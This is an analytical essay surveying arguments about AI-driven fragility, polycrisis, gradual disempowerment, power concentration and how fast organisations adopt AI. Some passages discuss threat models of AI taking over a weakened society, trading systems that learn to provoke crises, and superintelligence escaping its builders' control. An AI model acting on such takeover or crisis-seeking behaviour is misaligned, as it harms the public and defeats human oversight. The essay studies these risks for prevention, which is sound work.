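Very few people want to kill millions of strangers. Some who threaten to do so want something else, such as territory or the release of prisoners, and a government might be able to negotiate with them. The rest, who want destruction for its own sake, are rarer still and may not be very competent.

Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. They failed, which suggests that such weapons were hard to get, but a black ball of this type would by definition be easy to use. His figure of one person in a million is only a guess. If the figure were one in a hundred million, there would be 80 such people in the world. According to the table, they would be too few to devastate civilisation with a weapon that killed ten million people per attack, but enough with one that killed 100 million.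 The objection is therefore strong for moderately destructive weapons but weak for the worst ones. It does not apply to Type-2 threats, in which people with ordinary motives cause the damage.

Defensive technology might also make the panopticon unnecessary. Cheap vaccines and good masks, for example, could protect people from an engineered germ. Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability ends once people can afford adequate protection. His definition of a black ball also excludes any germ that ordinary medicine could contain. This doesn't settle the objection, because it leaves open whether any technology fits the definition. Protection could also come too late. Even if scientists invented a germ and its vaccine on the same day, an attacker would need to release the germ only once, while the vaccine would have to reach billions of people.

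In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) writes that neither Bostrom nor others who favour defensive technology have solved the general problem of how to get enough of it built. He points out that safety is often a public good, which protects people whether or not they pay for it, so markets supply too little. He suggests new financial instruments, or taxes on technologies that harm bystanders, possibly including an "AI danger tax".

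Ćirković wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which others, so that people can identify the black balls and avoid inventing them. He argues that a good car mechanic doesn't need to replace every part or monitor them all constantly, because he knows how the parts fit together and which are likely to fail. Ćirković accepts that nobody is close to having such a map. Publishing one might also be dangerous. Nielsen recounts that the weapons designer Ted Taylor told a journalist there was a very simple way to make a crude nuclear bomb, but refused to describe it. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design.

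### What remains undecided

Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, and it is hard to see how anyone could safely find out. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without more policing or global governance. He thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume something like this without arguing for it. Ordinary experiments can't settle which view is right, because both concern all the technologies people might ever develop. Whether a technology is disastrous also depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building regulations.

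A civilisation could be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting it. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fires would not normally start there, so its inhabitants might never have seen one. But once they understood enough chemistry, someone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sand alight. Burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the fire could spread across the planet. He has only roughly checked the chemistry, but the example shows why a long history without disaster is limited evidence of safety, since the inhabitants would have been safe only because they didn't yet know how to start the fire.

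It is also unclear whether surveillance could prevent catastrophes without helping tyrants. Nielsen is very wary of the panopticon, but would like researchers to look for "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it protects people's freedoms as well as their lives. He finds it encouraging that past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, since this leaves obvious improvements to try. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens, and seems to have done much less harm. But Apple cannot imprison people, and its customers can leave, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a world government with the same information would behave.

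## The view that AI could make global systems too complex to manage

Bostrom worried that humanity might invent a single technology that destroys civilisation. In *The fragile world hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) argued that civilisation might collapse even without such an invention, because new technologies depend on older ones and the whole system could become too fragile to survive a shock. He proposed this as a fifth kind of vulnerability, in addition to Bostrom's four.

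The argument that the world could become too complex to manage comes mainly from writers other than Bostrom. The closest match in his work is the Type-2b vulnerability, in which each person does a little harm, whereas each person in Manheim's scenario may be making an improvement.

Manheim wrote about technology in general and said little about AI, but others have since made related arguments about it. These writers disagree about whether the result would be a sudden collapse, a tyranny, or a rich world that people no longer influence.

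### How one failure leads to others

A system is tightly coupled when a failure in one part quickly spreads to the rest, usually because there is no spare stock, spare time or other supplier to absorb it. Manheim's example is farming. A family farm once depended on the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. Losing any of them would eventually stop the work, but farms rarely had trouble at the same time, so a neighbour could lend a horse. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and a remote server that controls how much water each field gets. If the server fails, it will probably fail for neighbouring farms too.

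Adding parts can make a system less reliable even if every part is as good as before. If a system needs all of its *N* parts, and each part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ).

If each part has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, a system of ten parts has about a 10% chance of failing that year, and a system of 100 parts has a 63% chance.

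A separate calculation shows how far a failure might spread. If each failure triggers *R* others on average, one failure leads to *R* more, then *R*² more, and so on. The expected total is 1 + *R* + *R*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *R*) when *R* is below 1.

| *R* | Expected total failures | Expected total if *R* falls by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.2 |
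| 1 | unbounded | 10 |

The expected total stays unbounded for any *R* above 1. The number of real systems is finite, however, so some cascades would stop early by chance and others would continue until few working systems remained. *R* can also change during a crisis, falling if operators disconnect their systems in time and rising if the early failures occupy all the repair crews. The danger is easy to miss because the expected total rises steeply as *R* approaches 1. A company that saved money on spare capacity might move *R* from 0.9 to 0.95 without noticing, which would double the expected total from 10 to 20.

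Many systems can also fail together, without one failure causing another, if they all depend on the same thing. Suppose 100 banks each use an AI model that makes a serious mistake on 1% of days. If the mistakes are independent, an average of one bank a day makes one, and the chance that ten or more do so on the same day is less than one in a million. If all 100 banks use the same model, the average is still one mistake a day, but no bank makes a mistake on 99 days out of 100, and every bank makes the same mistake on the other day. A regulator who inspected the banks one at a time would see no difference between the two cases, because each bank makes a mistake on 1% of days in both.

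Shared dependence is often hidden. Manheim describes car makers who had tried to protect their supply of parts. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down one pigment factory, they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought from it. Researchers who then looked at consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms found that 12 to 13% of the firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further back.

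Different suppliers may also use the same method and so share its flaws. Processors from several makers had the Spectre security flaws because they all guessed which instructions would come next in order to run faster. Similarly, a bank that buys AI from three companies may get less protection than it expects if all three trained their models in similar ways on similar data.

### Why fragility might keep growing

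Manheim's full hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the chance of a shock that causes complete collapse approaches certainty. His main reason is that companies spend less on reliability than would be best for everyone. A company that fails can lose no more than its own value, but its failure may also hurt its customers and their customers.

Moderate spending may even make the eventual failure worse. It prevents the small breakdowns that would have revealed a weakness, so people keep building on the flawed design. By the time something goes wrong, they may be four or five steps beyond the last safe design. Going back is hard because firms have scrapped the old machines and the workers who understood them have left.

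People currently compensate for a lot of fragile technology by improvising when it fails. AI matters most to Manheim's case where it replaces these people. He cites Richard Danzig's argument that competition pushes humans out of automated systems. If a company's AI did a job perfectly for ten years, the company might no longer employ anyone who could do that job without it.

Manheim also says he would be wrong if new technology favoured robustness in every critical field, if the economy became so rich that spare capacity was cheap, or if people became good at finding weaknesses in advance, which AI could help them do. Complex systems don't have to be fragile. Engineers designed computer networks, for example, to keep working when parts fail. Manheim accepts this but points out that engineers prepare for the faults they expect.

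The word "indefinitely" makes Manheim's hypothesis weaker than it sounds. With a constant 0.1% chance of collapse per year, collapse would also become almost certain in the long run, but the cumulative chance would take almost 700 years to reach 50%. Manheim gives no date or yearly probability, so his argument doesn't show how urgent the problem is.

### Harms that make one another worse

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, starts from the damage AI might do to society rather than from machinery. A polycrisis is a set of harms that interact, causing more total damage than they would separately.

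Bales makes three assumptions about the coming decades. The first is that no single actor is powerful enough to defy everyone else. The second is that change is fast, but slow enough for people to follow with the help of AI tools and quicker institutions. The third is that AI agents become common, but none has an insatiable goal like that of the imaginary AI that conquers the world to make paperclips. These assumptions rule out the usual starting points for an AI catastrophe, so he can ask whether a more ordinary world would be safe.

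He then claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that the interactions between them will make things much worse, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. The harms he considers include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. Some of these have happened on a small scale without AI. The WannaCry cyberattack, for example, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

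The harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. If a city's hospitals can treat 100 emergency patients a day, they can cope with a cyberattack or a chemical accident that injures 80 people. But if both happen on the same day and each injures 80, 60 people go without treatment. Bales gives the real example of covid, which at its worst left Britain's health system with little capacity for anything else.

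Other harms reduce people's willingness or ability to act. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities may not notice how bad things have become. Disinformation can stop everyone else from agreeing on what the problem is.

One chain of harms in Bales's paper begins with automation. AI replaces workers, wages fall or unemployment rises, and most of the gains go to people who own capital. As inequality grows, more people try to join the elite, and many fail. He draws on Peter Turchin and on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that those who fail may try to overthrow the elite with support from an alienated public. The unrest weakens the state, so it can't enforce rules against monopolies just as AI gives a few people, companies or countries a growing advantage. The winners use automated armies and surveillance to keep their position, and if they keep it permanently, humanity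 loses its potential.

The chain therefore ends in the extreme concentration of power that Bales's starting assumptions rule out. He allows this because those assumptions describe only how the world starts. The chain also requires the state to be weak in the middle and very strong at the end. In a note, he suggests that a weak state might be vulnerable to a coup, after which the new rulers could use AI to build a strong one.

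The chain reaches its end only if every link holds. If there are five links and each has a 50% chance of holding once the previous one has, the whole chain has about a 3% chance of holding. At 80% per link, the chance is about 33%. These percentages are only illustrations, and other chains could lead to the same outcome. Bales describes two other endings. People might hand most decisions to AI because rivals who did so were winning, or a society worn down by crises might be unable to resist AI systems that tried to take over.

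He claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies the ways a mission might fail. He also leaves out most of the ways AI could help, such as better defence against cyberattacks, because he is interested in the worst cases. His paper therefore doesn't show that the harms would outweigh the benefits.

### A slow build-up and a sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a superintelligence that suddenly seizes control, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse it can't recover from. Bales regards her argument as complementary to his. She relies more than he does on systems analysis, the study of how disturbances spread through connected parts, and imagines a specific event triggering the collapse.

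Her main scenario is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fake videos have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use AI to attack power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Governments can't coordinate a response because nobody trusts what they are told, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

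The scenario contains AI assistants and agents but no superintelligence, and people still choose to launch the attacks and start the wars. Her figures are part of the story, not forecasts, and she calls for computer simulations to test the idea.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as covid showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But covid is better evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide than that its effects would be permanent. Her argument also depends on the separate claim that civilisation could not recover from a collapse.

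A collapse that people recovered from could still be a "risk factor", Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's term for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. Their example is a war between great powers, which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Widespread blackouts could also be a risk factor, because a government struggling to restore electricity would be worse at containing an engineered germ.

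### Losing influence without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without any system breaking down. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. A coffee drinker can rely on farmers, lorry drivers and baristas she has never met because they want her money, which she has because someone needs her work. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy.

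If AI did the work more cheaply, this connection would weaken. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to those that didn't. People would stop learning skills that AI was about to master, which would make it even harder to do without AI. Companies that profited from replacing people could use the money to influence politics and culture, so voters might not be able to reverse the change.

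Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities. The group counts a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, even if living standards don't fall.

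Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI might work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, even if every AI obeys a human owner. If owners could oversee their AI, they would seem to have the power, and the danger would be the familiar one of a small elite. Competition is another reason owners might lack control. A factory owner could order her AI to keep the human staff, and it would obey, but her rivals would then undercut her.

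The arguments require different kinds of AI. Manheim's doesn't require agents, or even AI. Much of Bales's chain could start with tools in Karnofsky's narrow sense, but the automated armies at its end could not be such tools. Kasirzadeh includes agents that carry out attacks for people. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI that does jobs and makes decisions, which makes it an agent by Karnofsky's definition, though none of it has to disobey or seek power. Narrow tools might cause some of the same drift if managers approved whatever the software recommended.

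Ngo once counted a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano among the arguments about narrow AI. The essay describes a slow catastrophe in which AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose their ability to steer the future towards what they really want. Ngo removed it from his survey after Christiano said he hadn't meant it to be about narrow AI that isn't an agent. Christiano had in mind systems that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals.

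In their discussion, Ngo suggested that Facebook's news feed already steers the world, in a weak sense, towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano compared this to a toaster steering the world towards more toast. Improving the toaster won't make it better at shaping the long-term future, but he feared reasoning that would get better at this as the technology improved. Ngo also asked why people couldn't keep working on the problem and replace bad systems with better ones. Christiano thought they might try and fail, because the problem could be very hard and change might be accelerating.

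Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse, so that in their accounts society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have reinterpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed how they developed.

This is somewhat unfair to both papers. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit's group asks directly whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that people might not be able to, because companies would use their wealth to influence the politics and culture people would need to resist them. But that only predicts who would win a political fight, and Jedlička is right that neither paper says much about how it would unfold.

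Resistance might not make the world safer, however. Jedlička compares fears about AI to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could itself cause major social upheaval. In the cascade formula, resistance lowers *R* when it leads to repairs and raises it when it leads to violence.

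### Failures that ended in recovery

Ngo considered the possibility that a single AI might one day run a service such as the internet or the electrical grid, so that one bug or virus could cause widespread damage. He thought this was "a fairly predictable problem that normal mechanisms will handle", especially since so many people mistrust AI. Two large failures, neither involving modern AI, give some idea of how well normal mechanisms work.

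The first was the "flash crash" in American financial markets on 6 May 2010. According to the official study by two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought contracts and began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

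Share indexes, already down that day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes. As many traders withdrew, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before. Some shares sold for a penny. Then an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices were back to normal within about 15 minutes. The selling program had followed its operator's instructions, though the study's account of the crash is probably incomplete, since American authorities later charged a London trader with contributing to it through fake orders.

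On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, which crashed and couldn't restart normally. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, so the fault grounded flights and delayed surgery in several countries. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Within a week the company reported that over 97% were working again. All the affected computers had received the same file, so the failure didn't have to spread from one to another.

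Financial authorities now worry that AI could combine the two problems. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and then all sell at once under stress. It also said a trading system could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from many countries, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data on how much firms rely on the same suppliers. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs criticised the country's regulators for waiting to see what would happen, and asked for stress tests that simulate a market shock caused by AI. None of these bodies reported that AI had already caused a crisis.

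Ngo was right that normal mechanisms could handle failures like these, but they were less good at preventing them. A reader who offered Ngo the flash crash as a counterexample added that new rules hadn't stopped a similar episode on 24 August 2015, when many exchange-traded funds sold for far less than the shares they held were worth.

In both cases, recovery also depended on things that had not failed. The futures exchange could pause trading because its safeguard didn't rely on the programs that were selling. After the CrowdStrike update, more than 99% of Windows computers still worked, and technicians knew how to repair the rest. The two recoveries are therefore weak evidence about whether people could recover from a failure that reached nearly every computer at once, or that came after they had forgotten how to work without AI. The failures people have already survived are also not a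 reliable guide to every future failure, since a collapse without recovery could happen only once.

### Circuit breakers, backups and firewalls

A circuit breaker stops activity automatically when something unusual happens, as the futures exchange's did in 2010. It lowers *R* by giving people time to check what is happening before their systems react to one another. Breakers suit markets because they can close for a few minutes without much harm. A hospital or a power grid can't simply stop, so it needs a way to keep running at a lower level, for example with paper records or local generators.

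Circuit breakers can also cause problems. On a single day in August 2015, they halted trading over 1,200 times. With some shares halted and others still trading, traders struggled to value the funds that held them.

Redundancy means keeping a spare that can take over. If a system and its backup each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each one's failures come from a flaw they share, they fail together about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as often. A second copy of the same AI model is a poor backup because it shares the first copy's flaws. Manheim contrasts technology with ecosystems, in which several species can often do the same job, so a disease that kills one may spare the others. A hospital could get similar protection from a model built in a different way, or from staff who regularly practise without AI.

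Companies can also limit shared failures by sending an update to a few customers first. CrowdStrike adopted gradual releases after its outage. This approach would also work for AI models if flaws appear soon enough for someone to notice them before the wider release.

All of these measures cost money in normal times, and Manheim's argument implies that companies won't buy enough of them unless governments require or pay for them. He adds that policing and better motives, two of Bostrom's remedies for a vulnerable world, would not help much, since nobody in this scenario is trying to cause harm. He instead wants research funders to consider how each new technology might fail and to invest in technologies that make systems more resilient.

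Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Such a network might have noticed that the 100 banks all used the same model. She doesn't say what level of risk should prompt the network to act, and that level would be hard to set for a kind of collapse that has never happened.

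*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests "firewalls" between the economy, politics and culture to keep trouble in one from spreading to the others. These include limits on corporate political speech and on the movement of money between sectors. The paper also suggests requiring human deliberation for some important decisions, even if AI would be quicker, so that people don't lose the ability to make them. The supporting evidence comes from a simulation Sahoo designed, so it shows what follows from the simulation's assumptions rather than what would happen in a real society.

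Circuit breakers and backups would do little about gradual disempowerment. Circuit breakers react to sudden changes, but in the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy may be growing quickly and every service may be working. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests that people would have to manage much of this risk downstream, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. Kulveit's group wants researchers to find ways to measure how much influence people still have, but admits that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop that influence from declining.

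## The view that these harms would stay limited

If organisations take decades to adopt AI, people will have decades to notice a loss of influence and resist it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect change at roughly this pace in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will arrive gradually, as those of earlier inventions did. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

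"AI as Normal Technology" treats the dangers of obedient AI as serious but "unlikely to be existential". The harms it considers likely include inequality, concentration of power, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian governments. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, these harms matter far more than the risk of a machine misinterpreting its instructions and destroying the world.

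### Capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor separate what an AI system can do from its power to change the world. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but in their view a capable system becomes dangerous only if it gains power and people lose control of it. Many safety researchers try to give powerful AI the right aims, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining the power. They think organisations already have good reasons to do so. A company won't let a system make important decisions until it has done well at less important ones.

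Like Gwern, they doubt that having a human approve every decision would work for long. They prefer audits, automatic shutoffs, reversible actions and "least privilege", giving a program access only to what its task requires. They expect more and more jobs to consist of this kind of oversight, much as factory workers went from manual labour to supervising machines. This also responds to Hadshar's worry that people will have no labour left to withhold. Once a machine can do a task cheaply, the task loses value, and people move to work that machines can't yet do.

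Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could outwit a country. They predict that it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their standard of evidence on persuasion is high. An AI that raised more money for charity than a human fundraiser wouldn't clearly prove them wrong, because people often give willingly. But someone who wanted power might not need to persuade anyone to act against their own interests. In Hadshar's example of tailored lobbying, a member of Congress who accepts help with the next election benefits from the deal.

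The argument about power works better against the risk that AI will rebel than against the risk that its owner will use it to seize power. A would-be dictator can test his systems thoroughly, limit their access and keep an off switch, and these precautions make the systems more useful to him. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that humans have always used technology to increase their power. If AI does the same, whoever has the best AI gains an advantage over everyone else. They recognise this danger in one passage, where they imagine a company so large that its mistakes could bring down civilisation, and call its size a bigger problem than the accident. They also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study, so the essay does not address the danger of an automated army.

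### How quickly organisations change

Narayanan and Kapoor expect limited harm mainly because they think a new capability affects society only after someone has turned it into a product and organisations have changed how they work. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and train workers differently.

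Safety concerns slow adoption further. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Errors like this are hard to find in complex models, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that organisations making important decisions about people still mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods.

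Surveys that count users can exaggerate AI's impact. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by Bick, Blandin and Deming, who found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. It took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, from which the researchers estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range are a quarter of the corresponding share of hours. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

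Later figures show rapid uptake in some places and delay in others. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. Anthropic sells AI, and the 40% may include employees who use a chatbot only once a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that programmers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release. Hospitals often took another three to five years to widely adopt medical AI that had matched human diagnosis in research.

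Effects on the whole economy are harder to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) called the evidence mixed because uptake was unusually fast but had produced no visible aggregate effect. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reported that even the journalist Derek Thompson, a critic of their views on safety, agreed with them about the economy. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

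In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on two case studies. Kirgis and colleagues had described two such cases in July, in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions but the original authors rejected both results. Doing the engineering without help is a remarkable ability, but the rejections show why an employer might still hesitate to rely on such agents.

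Narayanan and Kapoor would predict a wide gap between what AI can do and its effect on the economy so far, but the same gap would appear if rapid change were about to begin. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend time and money reorganising before the gains show up. People who expect rapid adoption also think that more capable AI could adapt itself to each workplace and learn on the job, which would remove many of the delays. Economic figures from early 2026 can't show whether rapid change is coming, because they reflect the effects of less capable systems.

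How quickly firms adopt AI may also be a poor guide to how quickly a tyrant could use it. Hospitals adopt it slowly because mistakes hurt patients and lead to lawsuits. A government that can ignore lawsuits, and that accepts many false alarms to avoid missing an opponent, could use a tool that a hospital would reject. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their May essay that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were discussing cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a small group planning a coup would be in a similar position. A police ministry would still have to go through that process, because it has its own habits and incompatible computers. Venezuela's surveillance system, for example, was still fragmented after two decades of imports.

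Slow change also helps only if people use the time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media. After a series of safety problems, the self-driving company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. Regulators did much less about social media, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. A gradual concentration of power would be more like social media, because there would be no single accident to investigate.

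Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and someone could accept their median and still see a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. They would object that the 5% is a personal judgement, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of past accidents that insurers use to estimate the chance of a car accident. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to their own judgement that these harms are "unlikely" to be existential, for which they give little separate argument. They do not discuss at length whether a surveillance state, once built, could become permanent.

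### Resilience instead of restriction

Their preferred policy is resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Some measures would protect institutions that limit the powerful, such as a free press. Others would help specific defenders. For example, a government could fund security testing for hospitals and power grids, or require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders. None of these measures requires knowing who will build the next dangerous model.

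They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. Their first, practical objection is that AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for a nuclear bomb. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. To maintain a longer gap, a government would have to keep adding restrictions, first on open-weight models, then on paid access to the others, and perhaps on where researchers may travel.

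The second objection is that these restrictions could contribute to the harms discussed here. If only a few companies may build powerful AI, they face less competition, and many products come to depend on the same few models and share their flaws. The government also gains a say over what people may build, publish and research. Kapoor and Narayanan fear a "permanent expansion of government powers", since AI won't be the last dangerous digital technology. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later reversed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. But they also mention that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped to expand FBI surveillance, and that people accepted this increase in government power.

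This objection can be raised against both Aguirre's ban and Bostrom's panopticon. Aguirre would reply that spreading powerful AI widely also creates dangers, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They acknowledge that promoting competition and open models might make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend promoting both cautiously while staying ready to change course.

Resilience is also politically difficult because it requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and companies to cooperate for years, whereas a president can restrict an AI company by decree. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government is bad at this kind of work and has done little of it. They think the remedy is to make ordinary policymaking work better. They fear drastic controls, and expect governments to turn to them if that remedy fails.

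### Steps missing from the gradual scenarios

Petr Jedlička also doubts that society would slide smoothly into catastrophe, but he expects conflict where Narayanan and Kapoor expect adaptation. Besides objecting that Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit and colleagues' scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, Jedlička lists processes that he thinks they leave out or barely develop:

- **Interpretation.** People respond to what they believe AI is doing, so two societies with the same technology may react differently.
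- **Organised conflict.** People whose income depends on the AI industry may form one political bloc, and people who have lost work or independence another. Many of the latter are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.
- **Early choices that are hard to reverse.** Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and later railways had to live with the result.
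- **Differences between countries.** The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and welfare systems, so AI will spread through them at different speeds.
- **Personal reactions.** Some people will become attached to AI companions, while others will resist machines that seem to limit their freedom.

As Jedlička reads them, Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. Their scenario therefore depends on the same surveillance and automated enforcement that a dictator would need. Their argument about competition also suggests that differences between countries might not limit the harm, because a country that kept people in charge might fall behind one that didn't. But a rich country might accept slower growth, as the European Union sometimes does when it regulates, so this argument is strongest where falling behind would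 mean military defeat. They have less to offer on how people's beliefs and attachments would change.

Jedlička's list doesn't show that the harms would stay limited. Hard-to-reverse choices are one way a bad political system can become permanent. His historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but he concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. He also accepts that suppressing an uprising might make a government stronger, "permanently determining a society's path".

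Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly require separate evidence for each step. In their account, people must first hand important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose every realistic way to regain it. Handing over decisions isn't enough if people can still overrule the system, replace it, or change the institutions that use it. Adoption figures are therefore evidence mainly about the first step, and even very fast adoption would not show that people had lost every realistic way to regain influence.

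### If the period of obedient AI is short

Others think tyranny and complexity are minor worries because something much worse will arrive first. In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that AI will be able to do approximately everything better than people "within our natural lifetimes", and that it is a mistake to plan as if its abilities will stop where they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that it hardly matters who builds superintelligence, because the builder won't control it.

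The argument against worrying about obedient AI is that AI strong enough to run a police state is only a few steps from AI that can improve itself, and competition will push developers to take those steps. If nobody has learned to make self-improving AI obey, a dictator would lose control of it just as a democracy would. His regime might last only a few years before it and all other governments ended.

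Some people in the industry also think there is little time. In 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* also quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Wang believed a good outcome was still possible if the whole industry changed course, so his warning supports the claim that time is short more than it supports the claim that disaster is certain.

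A short period of obedient AI would leave less time for a takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year carries a 1% chance that someone establishes a permanent world regime. The total chance is about 3% over three years and about 26% over 30 years. If superintelligence then has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, superintelligence accounts for nearly all the risk in the three-year case. But the yearly chance of a takeover would probably be highest at the end of the period, when the tools were most powerful and the leading developer might be furthest ahead.

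A regime that formed during those few years could also outlast them. A world government that feared losing control of superintelligence could ban its development and use the AI it already had to enforce the ban. The period of obedient AI would then end only if the regime allowed it to. A dictator of a single country couldn't do this, because rivals abroad would continue development, so this argument requires a regime with worldwide reach or an agreement among the few countries able to build superintelligence.

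The rulers might instead go ahead and build superintelligence. If engineers did learn to make it obey, whoever was in power then would choose its goals, a case Bostrom described in 2002. If the engineers failed, the regime would have made that failure more likely, because a small group working in secret has fewer critics to tell it that its system isn't safe.

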